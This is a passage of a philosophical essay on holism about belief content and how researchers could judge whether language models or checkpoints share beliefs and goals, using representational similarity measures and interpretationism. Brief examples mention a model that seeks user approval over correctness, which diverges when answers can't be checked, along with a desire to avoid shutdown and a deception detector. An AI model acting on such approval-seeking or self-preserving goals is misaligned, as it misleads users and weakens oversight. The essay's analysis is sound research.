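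On Block's version of the theory, narrow content is holistic but reference is not. Two models can therefore share the belief, in the wide sense, that Paris is in France if their words refer to the same city and country. They can also disagree, and a single model can change its mind. A holist can also keep the claim that newer models have fewer false beliefs about geography, since it compares models' beliefs with the facts.

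Predicting what a system will do is harder. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, discusses the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who learns as a child in Paris to say "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English and says "London is not pretty", without realising it is the same city. In wide terms, he believes both that the city is pretty and that it is not. But Pierre reasons well, and we can't understand his behaviour until we see that he thinks of the city in two ways.

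An AI agent could be in Pierre's position. Suppose it wants to protect Ana Ortega's files but doesn't know that she is customer 4471. If someone asks it to delete customer 4471's files, it may well do so, even though in wide terms these are the files it wants to protect. We need to know how the agent thinks of the customer to predict what it will try to do, but we also need the wide content to predict whose files will disappear.

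Fodor hoped to explain Pierre's behaviour without a second kind of content. On his view, "London" and "Londres" have the same content, and the difference between the two symbols is enough to explain what Pierre does. Bilgrami replies with another of Kripke's examples, in which someone hears of a pianist called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski and doesn't realise that they are the same man. Since there is only one name, the only reason to say that the person has two mental symbols is that they draw different inferences about the pianist and the politician, so the inferences explain the person's behaviour. The same would be true of an agent that saw one customer number in two documents and took it to belong to two people.

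If narrow content is holistic, two-factor theories lose many of the generalisations that would help predict behaviour. Block describes an argument that even ordinary learning changes narrow content. Twins grow up in different communities, one where "grug" means beer and one where it means whisky. At ten they are internally alike, so their narrow contents match. By twelve, one has learned that grug is beer and the other that it is whisky. Block thinks their narrow contents now differ, which would mean that at least one twin's has changed. By the same argument, two copies of a model would stop sharing the narrow content of "grug" after training on glossaries that define the word differently.

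According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Lepore ask what connects the two factors, narrow meaning and reference, and why something couldn't have the same narrow meaning as "water" but refer to the number four. If the factors can vary independently, learning that two models refer to the same thing gives us no reason to expect them to treat it alike.

Lewis has a possible answer, because he derives wide content from narrow content and facts about the thinker's surroundings. A person on Earth believes that the stuff they have heard of under the name "water" falls from clouds. That stuff is H₂O, so their belief is about H₂O. Their twin has the same narrow belief but has heard of XYZ under that name, so the twin's belief is about XYZ. Nobody has heard of the number four as a liquid that falls from clouds, so it is a poor candidate for the referent of "water". Applying this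 answer to a language model requires an account of how text connects the model to things like water, which is a question for theories of reference.

### The beliefs that matter in one conversation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bilgrami distinguishes between a person's aggregate contents, which depend on everything they believe, and local contents, which depend only on the beliefs relevant in a particular context. He draws this distinction instead of positing two kinds of content. People have very different beliefs about sugar, but when someone offers sugar with coffee, the only relevant beliefs may be that it is sweet and has a certain colour, texture and taste. Two people who share those beliefs share the local content of "sugar" in that context, even if one is a chemist who has many other beliefs about it.

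A holist can still generalise across models in a study that gives them all the same prompt. If a user asks how to sweeten coffee, the models may share every belief about sugar that matters to the question. A researcher could then say that, in this context, they all believe sugar would work.

But suppose the user then says that she has diabetes. The models' beliefs about blood glucose are now relevant, and these may differ. Even within a single model, the word "sugar" now has a different local content, although the model's weights haven't changed. Treating the whole conversation as one context would avoid this change, but then the content of the model's first answer would depend on something the user hadn't yet said. In either case, the researcher can't assume that the models' agreement about coffee extends to a conversation about diabetes.

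The same prompt may also make different beliefs relevant in different models. One might treat the question about coffee as a question about taste, and another as a question about health. The difficulty is worse when models disagree, because the belief they disagree about is usually relevant. Bilgrami's remedy is to include in the local content only what the parties agree on. But suppose one model believes that brown sugar is safe for people with diabetes and another doesn't. If we leave this belief out, the content the models share doesn't explain why only one of them recommends brown sugar.

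The Stanford Encyclopedia raises another objection. Suppose two speakers both believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and someone asks them to name a product that comes from only one type of plant. Their belief is relevant, so it helps fix what they mean by "sugar", and the answer "sugar" seems bound to be correct. But the answer is wrong, because some sugar comes from beet. Models that learn from overlapping text may well share mistakes, and a theory of content shouldn't imply that those mistakes are true.

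### Meanings that belong to a community

The philosopher Tyler Burge's best-known example is a man who tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge thinks the man has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some wider disease of his own invention, because his community uses "arthritis" for a disease of the joints.

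A holist can make content more stable by holding that the inferences a whole community endorses fix what a word means. People who draw different inferences can then still mean the same thing by the word. Similarly, a model that knows that gout is a form of arthritis and one that doesn't could both have beliefs about arthritis. Further training could change which inferences a model draws without changing what its beliefs are about.

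The philosopher Robert Brandom appeals to the inferences that people *should* draw. Chemists may change their minds about the atomic number of gold, but the inference they should draw about it stays the same. Some correct inferences do change, however. Someone who knows that an object is gold might be right to infer that it is worth less per ounce than platinum, until the price of gold rises. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this shouldn't change what "gold" means.

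Whether language models belong to the relevant community is unclear. They learn from its text and answer its members, who correct them by its standards. But learning from a community's text isn't enough to make a model a member, since a large collection of text comes from many communities, including some that use "football" for different sports. Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction because he means to use "arthritis" as doctors do. A model that accepts every correction, including false ones, hasn't shown that it defers to anyone in this sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who are sceptical about models' intentions, could object that models don't intend to follow anyone's usage.

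A community could still decide that a model's sentences have their ordinary English meanings, but that would settle only how to read the text, not what the model believes. The way a community uses words helps even less with a goal that emerges in training and that no human word describes.

If these accounts do apply to models, they make content easier to share but less useful for prediction. Knowing that a model has a belief about arthritis tells us what experts infer from it, or what the model should infer, but the model may not make those inferences. Meanings could also change over time. Experts change some of their beliefs every day, and if meaning is holistic at the level of the community, each change could affect the meaning of every word. A checkpoint's beliefs would then have different contents after a year, even if its weights had not changed.

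### Whose standards decide

In his 1983 book, Stich offers holists a way to keep ordinary talk about shared beliefs while giving up the idea that those beliefs objectively match. Block groups him with Putnam. Both argue that translating one person's words into another's isn't objective, because the translator has to decide how much weight to give to similarity in reference, social role and functional role, and these decisions depend partly on values.

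Suppose two models give 1931 as the year a bridge opened, but one of them can't answer questions about what a bridge is for or whether 1931 came before 1950. An auditor checking dates in a database might say that both models believe the bridge opened in 1931. An engineer who wants help with repairs might say that only one does. The auditor and the engineer could agree on every fact about how the models behave and still disagree about which models have the belief, because they give different weight to the missing inferences.

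On this view, the auditor can truthfully say that both models have the belief if everyone understands which standard the auditor is using, but can't say that they share it regardless of the standard. Brigandt also lets the purpose of a comparison decide which concepts people share, but he thinks a clear purpose gives a definite answer. Stich's view raises a harder problem for a science of AI beliefs. Block reports a dispute about whether this reply solves the problem of disagreement only by making meaning unsuitable for science. Stich argued against appealing to content in psychological explanation.

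The table gives one claim that each reply would save and one that it would lose.

| Reply | Saves | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified laws | For any *g* and *a*, a model that wants *g* and believes that *a* is necessary for it will try to do *a* | Models want to avoid shutdown |
| Most of a role | This model still believes that Paris is in France after an update | Every model with this belief draws a particular inference from it |
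| Two factors | Newer models have fewer false beliefs about geography | Models that believe the same thing in wide terms will act alike |
| Local contents | Given this prompt, these models all believe that sugar is sweet | A model means the same by "sugar" in every conversation |
| Communal or normative content | Models that draw different inferences can share beliefs about arthritis | Models with these beliefs infer what experts infer |
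| The ascriber's standards | By the auditor's standard, both models believe that the bridge opened in 1931 | Both models believe this by any standard |

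## Similar content in place of identical content

Holists can also ask how similar two models' beliefs are, instead of whether they are exactly the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gilbert Harman took roughly this approach in 1973, as did Block in 1986. Two people with different beliefs about cats may not mean exactly the same thing by "cat", but they agree about cats enough to discuss them with little trouble. Likewise, an update that changes a few of a model's beliefs about Paris might only slightly alter the content of its belief that Paris is in France. A claim about models with this belief could then cover every model whose belief is similar enough.

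To rely on similar content instead of identical content, holists need a way to measure similarity of content and a reason to think that similar contents have similar effects. Fodor and Lepore argue that holists have neither.

### Counting shared beliefs

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that any two things are similar in some respect. A belief about Paris and a belief about prime numbers are both beliefs, and a model may have acquired both from textbooks. So it means little to call two contents similar without saying how.

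*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) quotes Fodor's objection to the view that two people's concepts are similar if they share many of the beliefs that involve them. His example is two people whose concepts of George Washington are supposed to be similar because they believe many of the same things about him. If they literally share those beliefs, then some beliefs have identical contents, which the holist denied. If the beliefs are only similar, the holist has explained one similarity by appealing to others, without explaining what makes beliefs similar.

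The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that people's beliefs about a subject often aren't similar at all. Someone who has never visited Omaha may share hardly any beliefs about it with someone who grew up there, yet both can talk about the city.

The encyclopedia also describes a way out of Fodor's dilemma, which borrows from two-factor theories and matches beliefs by their reference. Two models' beliefs that Paris has a river would match if "Paris" and "river" refer to the same things in both. The similarity of their inferential roles would then depend on how many of their inferences match in this way. This avoids the circularity, but only because the holist has accepted that reference can be identical across models and doesn't depend on the whole web of belief.

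### Whether similar contents would explain behaviour

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that even a good measure of similarity wouldn't preserve the explanations people want from a theory of content. For example, someone in a coma on their deathbed is in a state similar to being dead, but isn't dead. So if two models' beliefs are merely similar, one may be true and the other false.

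Other examples concern action. If someone wants a diamond and believes the only way to get one is to go to a certain shop, we can expect them to go there. We can't expect this if they believe the shop sells only zircons, even though zircons are made to look like diamonds. This explanation works only if the belief is about the same thing the person wants.

But this example compares a desire and a belief in one person. A holist can require that desires and beliefs match exactly in content within each model, as Block's quantified law does, but require only similar content between models.

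The claim that models with similar goals will act in similar ways is harder to defend. Fodor and Lepore point out that a landscape with a tiger in it can look very much like one without, and that a mind is useful in large part because it responds differently to the two. Suppose one model wants to give users correct answers, and another wants to give answers that users will rate as correct. These goals are mostly similar, and the models might act alike in most conversations. They would act differently when a user couldn't check the answer, which may be the very case a safety researcher cares about. A single score for how similar the goals are would not show this difference.

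### Churchland's spaces of meaning

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought neural networks could supply the measure of similarity that holists need. In his account, each concept occupies a region of a space with many dimensions, and concepts that are close together have similar contents. He illustrates this with a space for recognising faces, in which each dimension stands for a property such as the width of the nose. He draws three dimensions but thinks the space people use has at least twenty.

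Fodor and Lepore reply that similarity depends on the choice of dimensions. If body weight replaced nose width as a dimension, faces that look alike could end up far apart. Different minds may also have different dimensions. Suppose you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and a friend has never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension that your friend's lacks. Distances in your space measure how similar your own concepts are to one another, but not how similar your concept of Nebraska is to your friend's. According to *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, Fodor and Lepore call this the collateral information problem.

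The same problem arises directly in language models. A model represents each word it reads as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a point in a space. If two models were trained separately, the twelfth number in one model's list has no special connection with the twelfth number in the other's, and the lists may even differ in length.

### Comparing distances instead of positions

Churchland answered in 1998 that two spaces can contain the same shape even if their dimensions differ. As a small example, the table gives the vectors that three imaginary models assign to three words, and the cosine of the angle between each pair of words. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. All these vectors have length 1, so multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives the cosine.

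| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine of cat and dog | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cosine of cat and car | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cosine of dog and car | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Suppose we make Model B by rotating all of Model A's word vectors by 90 degrees, so that each word's vector in B is at right angles to its vector in A. The two models have nothing in common if we compare the vectors' positions, but every pair of words has the same cosine similarity in both. If content depends on how words are related, A and B represent "cat" in the same way.

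Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, turned this idea into a measurement. They give two networks the same set of inputs and record the activations each input produces. Within each network, they calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. They then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. If aᵢⱼ is the distance between inputs i and j in the first network, bᵢⱼ is the distance between the same inputs in the second, and ā and b̄ are the average distances, the correlation over all pairs is:

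r = Σ(aᵢⱼ − ā)(bᵢⱼ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢⱼ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢⱼ − b̄)²]

The result, r, is 1 when the two lists of distances rise and fall together perfectly, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Rotating, shifting or enlarging either space doesn't change r, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions. r is 1 for Models A and B but only about 0.15 for Models A and C.

Laakso and Cottrell's measure also avoids Fodor's dilemma about George Washington. It matches points by the inputs that produced them, so nobody has to decide beforehand which beliefs the networks share. But it needs each point to be labelled with its input. If we swap the labels "cat" and "dog" in Model C, its structure matches A's exactly and r rises to 1. A researcher who had only the distances would therefore pair C's "cat" with A's "dog". That would be right if C used the two words the wrong way round, but not if C used "cat"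 for cats and associated them more closely with cars than A does. The distances are the same in both cases, so the researcher would also have to find out how C's words relate to animals, for example by asking it to label photographs.

Goldstone and Rogosky reached a similar view from the opposite starting point. They wrote an algorithm that pairs two people's concepts using only the similarities among each person's own concepts, and they present it as evidence that such relations can be enough to find matches. Their simulations also indicated that combining these relations with information from outside the system works better than using either alone. In the example, one correctly labeled photograph of a cat would be enough to show which of C's vectors to pair with A's "cat".

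### What the colour networks had in common

To test their measure, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They supplied the samples in four formats, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. Three formats encoded how much light a sample reflected at twelve wavelengths, using decimals, binary digits or smooth bumps of activity. The fourth gave only the sample's number in the data set, which was informative because the samples were grouped by colour.

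They trained five networks on each format, starting from different random weights. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same format and above 0.8 between networks that used different wavelength formats. Correlations with the networks that saw only the sample numbers were somewhat lower. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units, the units between input and output, from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The rest had an average correlation of 0.934 with networks of other sizes trained on the same format.

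These results show that networks can have very different weights, and even different numbers of units, and still arrange their inputs in nearly the same way. They don't show how much of the agreement came from the task. All the networks had to learn the same five categories, and any two networks that put reds near reds and blues near blues will agree to some extent. But in the second experiment, networks trained on wavelengths and networks trained on sample numbers had a correlation of only about 0.3, although both kinds had learned to sort the colours. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training probably caused this. Whatever the cause, two systems could give the same answers while arranging the samples quite differently.

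Churchland called this work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. They replied that he had confused semantic space with neural space. Each dimension of a semantic space stands for a property that the thinker ascribes to things, such as being heavy, while each dimension of a neural space stands for the activity of one neuron. Showing that two brains or networks are in similar neural states doesn't show that those states have similar contents, unless an argument connects the two kinds of similarity.

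They also give a counterexample. Suppose your concept of a rock depends only on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. Your friend's concept has the same three dimensions plus one for how alive things are, and your friend thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Your whole space fits inside your friend's, but the two concepts of a rock seem quite different.

The counterexample works against a rule that treats concepts as similar whenever one space fits inside another, which is how Fodor and Lepore read Churchland. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which correlates the distances in one space with those in the other. Your friend's extra dimension changes how far rocks are from turtles and from everything else, so the correlation would fall.

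Their demand for an argument from neural states to contents is harder to meet. Laakso and Cottrell borrow that argument from Churchland's theory that distances in activation space capture content. Their measure compares contents if that theory is right, but otherwise it compares only how networks arrange their inputs.

### Adding text to a model's corpus

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, take the idea of comparing relations and apply it to words in language models. They start from the hypothesis that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. A model that learns from these contexts represents each word by its relations to other words, so they count it as holistic. They distinguish absolute instability, which is change in a word's position, from differential instability, which is change in its distances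 from other words. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication.

In practice, they compare a word's nearest neighbours, the words whose vectors are most similar to its own. This works for models of different sizes, as long as they have the same words. The measure of distance still matters, because rotating a space preserves cosines and straight-line distances but can change "city-block" distances, which are measured along the axes. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 2 apart in city-block distance, but only about 1.41 apart after a rotation of 45 degrees. Grindrod and colleagues mistakenly say that rotation preserves this distance too.

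Their first test used a very simple model, which counted how often words appeared within ten words of each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, about 522,000 words long. They then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words and rebuilt the model. "Know" appears 1,405 times in Stein and three times in Hemingway. The similarity of "know" to "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and its nine nearest neighbours stayed the same and in the same order. "Glass" appears only twice in Stein but five times in the Hemingway story, which is set in a café. Its nearest neighbours changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table", and none of the original nine remained.

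The numbers for "know" changed so little that it is hard to see what difference this would make to anyone, though a radical holist could say that every word in the model changed its meaning, since nearly all the numbers changed. The change to "glass" also seems right, because the word had mostly meant a material and now often meant something to drink from.

In the second test, they trained Word2vec, a small neural network that learns word vectors by predicting missing words, on 372,194 Wikipedia articles (about 143 million words). They then trained another network on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which made the corpus about 15 per cent larger. The ten nearest neighbours of "can" stayed the same, except that the last two swapped places. But three of the ten changed for "atomism", which appears nine times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the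 encyclopedia. For example, "stoics" and "metaphysics" joined the list, and "hegelian" dropped out.

Grindrod and colleagues advise treating these results with caution, partly because Word2vec starts from random weights and produces different vectors each time it runs. Two runs on the same corpus would show how many of a word's neighbours change by chance, and three changes out of ten might be unremarkable. The tests also use only a few words as examples. Because the larger corpus always contained all of the smaller one, the tests are better evidence about the effect of adding data than about models that learned from different data.

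The paper defends a view about the meanings of words, which limits what its tests show about belief. It acknowledges Fodor and Lepore's argument that holism rules out generalisations about mental states, but sets it aside because the argument would apply only if someone used these models to explain such states. Two models could have the same neighbours for "Paris" and for "France" while one affirmed that Paris is in France and the other denied it. Similar neighbours are evidence that the models have similar concepts, but a researcher would still have to find out what each model does with them.

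In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) extends the account to current language models, which give a word different vectors depending on the surrounding text. For example, "glass" can have one vector in a sentence about windows and another in a sentence about wine. He argues that these vectors still form a network of similarities. But a comparison between two such models has to use the same sentences as well as the same words.

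### Whether separately trained models become alike

If models from different companies arranged their inputs in similar ways, a holist would have some reason to expect similar contents in models that nobody has tested. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that this happens as models become more capable. They suggested that models of text and models of images grow more alike because both kinds of data come from the same world. They tested this by giving captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then measuring what share of nearest neighbours the captions and pictures had in common. More capable language models matched the vision models better, but the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the shortfall was noise or a real difference.

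Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, ran a more demanding test on text models. They trained a system to translate one model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to passages, into another's. In training, the system never saw a passage that had been through both models, so it had to rely on the structure of the two spaces alone. Its translations still kept enough information to reveal facts about the original passages. This suggests that mistakenly pairing one model's "cat" with another's "dog" is much easier with three words than with many thousands of passages. With so many points, few wrong pairings will fit nearly as well as the right one.

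Neither result establishes why the models are alike. Language models often train on many of the same web pages, so they may agree because they share data rather than because they describe the same world. The reason matters a great deal for claims about all possible language models, since some would train on quite different text, but hardly at all for claims about the next model that a large company trains on the web.

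Similarity scores can also mislead. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. If they also have similar lengths, the distances between them are nearly equal, so comparing raw distances would give two random sets of vectors a high similarity score. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the average distance. With any measure, a researcher can shuffle the labels in one model and recalculate the score. If the shuffled score is about as high as the original, the original is no evidence of shared structure.

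Neuroscientists face the same difficulties when they compare brains with networks. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, developed a method similar to Laakso and Cottrell's, partly because it is hard to match units in a model to channels in a brain recording. The method became popular, but it has produced contradictory findings about how closely networks resemble primate visual systems. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how this could happen when researchers draw mistaken conclusions about mechanisms from similarity scores. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, object that comparing distances pair by pair misses the overall shape of a space. Two systems can therefore score as highly similar and still differ in ways that might affect what they do.

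### Checkpoints that drift

Identity is transitive. If one checkpoint has the same belief as a second, and the second has the same belief as a third, then the first and third have the same belief. Similarity is not transitive. If a researcher starts from one checkpoint and saves five more as training continues, each can have a similarity of 0.95 to the one before while the last is much less similar to the first.

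A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18.2 degrees. If every update turns the representation by that angle in the same direction, five updates turn it by about 91 degrees.

| Updates since the start | Similarity to the previous checkpoint | Similarity to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.95 | −0.02 |

If all the word vectors rotated together, as they do between Models A and B, their relations would stay the same and a holist of this kind would see no change in content. But Laakso and Cottrell's correlation is a cosine between two lists of distances, after subtracting each list's average, so the same arithmetic applies to it. The relations between a model's representations could change slightly with each update until almost no trace of the original pattern remained.

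This is close to the worst case. If the list was long and each update turned it in a random new direction, its similarity to the original after five updates would be about 0.95⁵, or 0.77. Real training might do either, or might undo some of its earlier changes. A developer who wants to claim that a model still has its original goal should therefore compare each checkpoint with the first one as well as the previous one.

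### How similar is similar enough

A generalisation about models that hold a particular belief needs a rule for which models it covers. If two models count as sharing a belief when their similarity is at least 0.9, model A may share it with model B, and B with model C, while A and C don't share it, so the rule doesn't sort models into separate groups.

One solution is to choose a reference model and include every model with a similarity of at least 0.9 to it. This gives a definite group, but its members may be less similar to each other than to the reference. Two models that differ from the reference in opposite directions could have a similarity of only 0.62 to each other. A different reference model would also give a different group.

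Grindrod and colleagues consider the same question about communication and offer two answers. The first is that success may be a matter of degree. Someone cooking dinner asks whether you like peas. You say yes, but they serve marrowfat peas, which you don't like. The two of you meant slightly different things by "peas" all along, but the difference counted as a failure only once it had an effect. The second answer is that there may be a threshold, but researchers would have to find it by observing when people complain of misunderstandings, since they couldn't find it in the structure of a model.

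Both answers can be adapted to predictions about AI systems. Under the first, a generalisation needs no threshold. Researchers could predict that the more similar two models' representations of a request are, the more often the models will respond to it in the same way, and test this by measuring both quantities in many pairs of models. Under the second, they could look for the lowest similarity at which a prediction made from one model still usually holds for another, then check that threshold on models they hadn't used to find it.

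A threshold found in this way would apply to one kind of prediction, much as Brigandt holds that which concepts people share depends on the purpose of the comparison. The model that wanted correct answers and the one that wanted highly rated answers would count as similar on almost any test that used questions whose answers users can check. To find the difference, the researcher would have to include questions whose answers users can't check.

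## Attributing beliefs and goals from patterns of behaviour

Laakso and Cottrell's measure compares the contents of two networks only if similar patterns of activation have similar contents. Interpretationists don't need that assumption, because they hold that a system has the beliefs and desires attributed to it by the best interpretation of its behaviour. On this view, two models can share a belief however different their patterns of activation are. Finding the best interpretation is hard, though, especially when a small change to a prompt can change what a model does.

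### Radical interpretation and the intentional stance

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, desires and means by his words. He imagines that we start out knowing Karl only as a physical system, but know every physical fact about him, including his past and how he would have moved in other circumstances. Lewis imagines this complete knowledge to dramatise the question, and isn't proposing a method that anyone could carry out.

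Davidson, who had posed the problem a year earlier, gave the interpreter much less information, which Chalmers describes as behaviour alone. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that the interpreter can't begin with detailed knowledge of what a speaker believes, and so must work out beliefs and meanings together. Suppose Karl shouts "Ionlay!" as a large dog runs past at dusk. The word might mean *dog*, or it might mean *lion* and Karl has mistaken the dog for one. To decide, the interpreter needs to hear him use the word on other occasions.

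Lewis lists six principles that an interpretation should satisfy as far as possible. Under his version of the principle of charity, the interpreter should credit Karl, the person being interpreted, with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his history. If Karl grew up with misleading evidence, the interpreter should ascribe to him the mistakes that anyone would make with that evidence. Under the rationalisation principle, the interpreter should choose beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. Lewis states this in terms of expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If Karl raises his arm, the interpreter should ascribe to him beliefs and desires on which no alternative had a higher expected utility.

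Charity is easier to apply to a model's beliefs than to its desires, because it is much clearer what a model ought to believe than what it ought to want. If a developer trains a model on documents that date an invented bridge to 1931, we should expect the model to believe them, since we would probably believe them too if we had read nothing else about the bridge.

Dennett's intentional stance is a later version of Davidson's approach. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act accordingly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) applies the stance to language models. The paper holds that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief helps us predict what it does. For example, a programmer may decide that a model "thinks" a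 project uses one tool when the project uses another, and correct the prompt to get a better answer.

### Different mechanisms, same interpretation

On this approach, systems that work very differently can easily share beliefs and desires. One chess program might search through millions of possible continuations, while another runs a neural network once and plays the move it ranks highest. If we can predict both by supposing that they want to win and believe their queen is in danger, then they share that desire and that belief. Smith and colleagues point out that a search program could often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of another's way, without containing anything that represents a discovered attack. Similarly, two checkpoints could share a belief even if researchers found no internal state common to both.

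But attributing beliefs from behaviour alone may be too generous. Block imagined a machine that stores suitable replies to every possible conversation and looks up the right one. If its replies matched those of a language model, an interpreter who could use only behaviour would have to give both the same beliefs. An interpreter who knew all the physical facts could object that the machine does no reasoning. Chalmers describes a similar project for AI, in which the interpreter may use a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Models with different weights could still share a belief, but researchers could look inside them to rule out a lookup table.

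In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis makes Karl's attitudes depend partly on other people. The correct interpretation of Karl is now the one given by the scheme that works best for his whole kind. Lewis compares him to a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of one design, a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17, even in a calculator where a defect gives that state unusual effects.

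Copies of one checkpoint are like these calculators. With a lineage of checkpoints, the attitudes we attribute may depend on which kind we choose. Suppose a state that leads to refusals in most versions of a model leads to compliance in one faulty version. The faulty version may still want to avoid harm if we interpret it along with the rest, but may not if we interpret it alone. Lewis accepts that attitudes are indeterminate when nothing settles which kind is right. We would better predict what the faulty version will do by interpreting it alone.

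### Two kinds of holism

An interpreter can't ascribe a belief or desire in isolation. Someone who opens an umbrella may believe it is raining and want to stay dry, or believe it is sunny and want shade. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, say that interpretationists treat belief and desire as a "package deal", and quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

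Holism about ascription is the view that we can ascribe attitudes only in sets. It is easily confused with holism about content, the view that the content of each belief depends on all the others, but doesn't entail that view. The phrase "whatever they are" in Stalnaker's definition of desire helps to show why. A system needs some beliefs to have a desire, but the definition doesn't require any particular ones. If someone who wants bread learns that the bakery closes on Sundays, they may go to a different shop, but they still want bread.

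Holism about ascription is compatible with atomism about content. Suppose the content of an internal state depends only on its causal connection with something in the world, and the state counts as a belief only if it works with desires to guide action. Then nothing could have beliefs without desires. Yet a model could learn a hundred new facts about Paris without changing the content of its belief that Paris is in France, as long as the causal connections with Paris and France stayed the same.

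Interpretationists think that having a belief consists in fitting the best overall interpretation of the whole pattern of behaviour, so each ascription depends to some extent on the others. But Jackman's account of Peter, Mary and the elephants shows that an interpreter can assign the same content to people whose other beliefs differ. Interpretationists can therefore be moderate holists about content and allow that two models share a belief.

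### One choice, two sets of attitudes

Beliefs and desires produce actions together, so a strong belief can make up for a weak desire. Suppose a coding agent will run a slow test if the probability that the test finds a bug, multiplied by the value of finding it, exceeds a threshold of 3. Model A assigns a probability of 0.8 and a value of 5, while Model B assigns a probability of 0.4 and a value of 10. Both products are 4, so both models run the test. A researcher who sees only this choice can't tell that A is more confident and B places more value on finding a bug.

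Changing the cost doesn't distinguish the two models, because both would run the test at any cost below 4 and skip it at any cost above 4. The researcher has to offer choices that isolate the probability or the value.

| Choice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test at a cost of 3 | 0.8 × 5 = 4, so runs it | 0.4 × 10 = 4, so runs it |
| Run the test at a cost of 5 | 4, so skips it | 4, so skips it |
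| Run a test that is certain to find the bug, at a cost of 7 | 1 × 5 = 5, so skips it | 1 × 10 = 10, so runs it |
| Run either the original test or one with a 0.6 chance of finding the bug, at the same cost | 4 against 3, so runs the original | 4 against 6, so runs the other |

The choice about the certain test shows that B values finding the bug more than A does. The choice between two tests shows that A's probability for the original test is above 0.6 and B's is below 0.6, whatever value they place on success. The researcher could repeat that choice with chances of 0.7 and 0.9 to establish that A's probability lies between them.

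Lewis notes that the zero point and unit of desire are arbitrary. If we doubled the value Model B places on every outcome, good or bad, it would make the same choices. So "B values finding the bug twice as much as A does" makes sense only by comparison with something else, such as the burden of running a test, and only if that burden matters equally to both models. It is safer to say that B would accept twice the burden A would to find the bug.

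Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle in which knowing any two helps us predict the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and then infer what it believes from what it does. There is no agreed list of basic drives for language models, so we often know only the action.

Even many choices may leave some details of a belief open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the view that there is never a single correct way to determine what someone means and believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who realises at work that they have left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. Likewise, two models could share the belief that a file is on a certain server even if nothing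 settled whether they agreed about which folder it was in.

### From answers to beliefs and goals

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ordinary conversation already gives strong evidence that language models have beliefs and goals. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They also count answering a question as an action, and hold that anything that acts has intentions and the goal of carrying them out.

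Cappelen and Dever offer these steps as evidence and don't claim that behaviour constitutes belief. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. Similarly, Block's lookup machine shows that good answers could mislead us, but that possibility alone is no reason to distrust them. Cappelen and Dever add that even a radical atomist could accept their argument, because atomists think one-belief minds are possible but don't expect to meet one.

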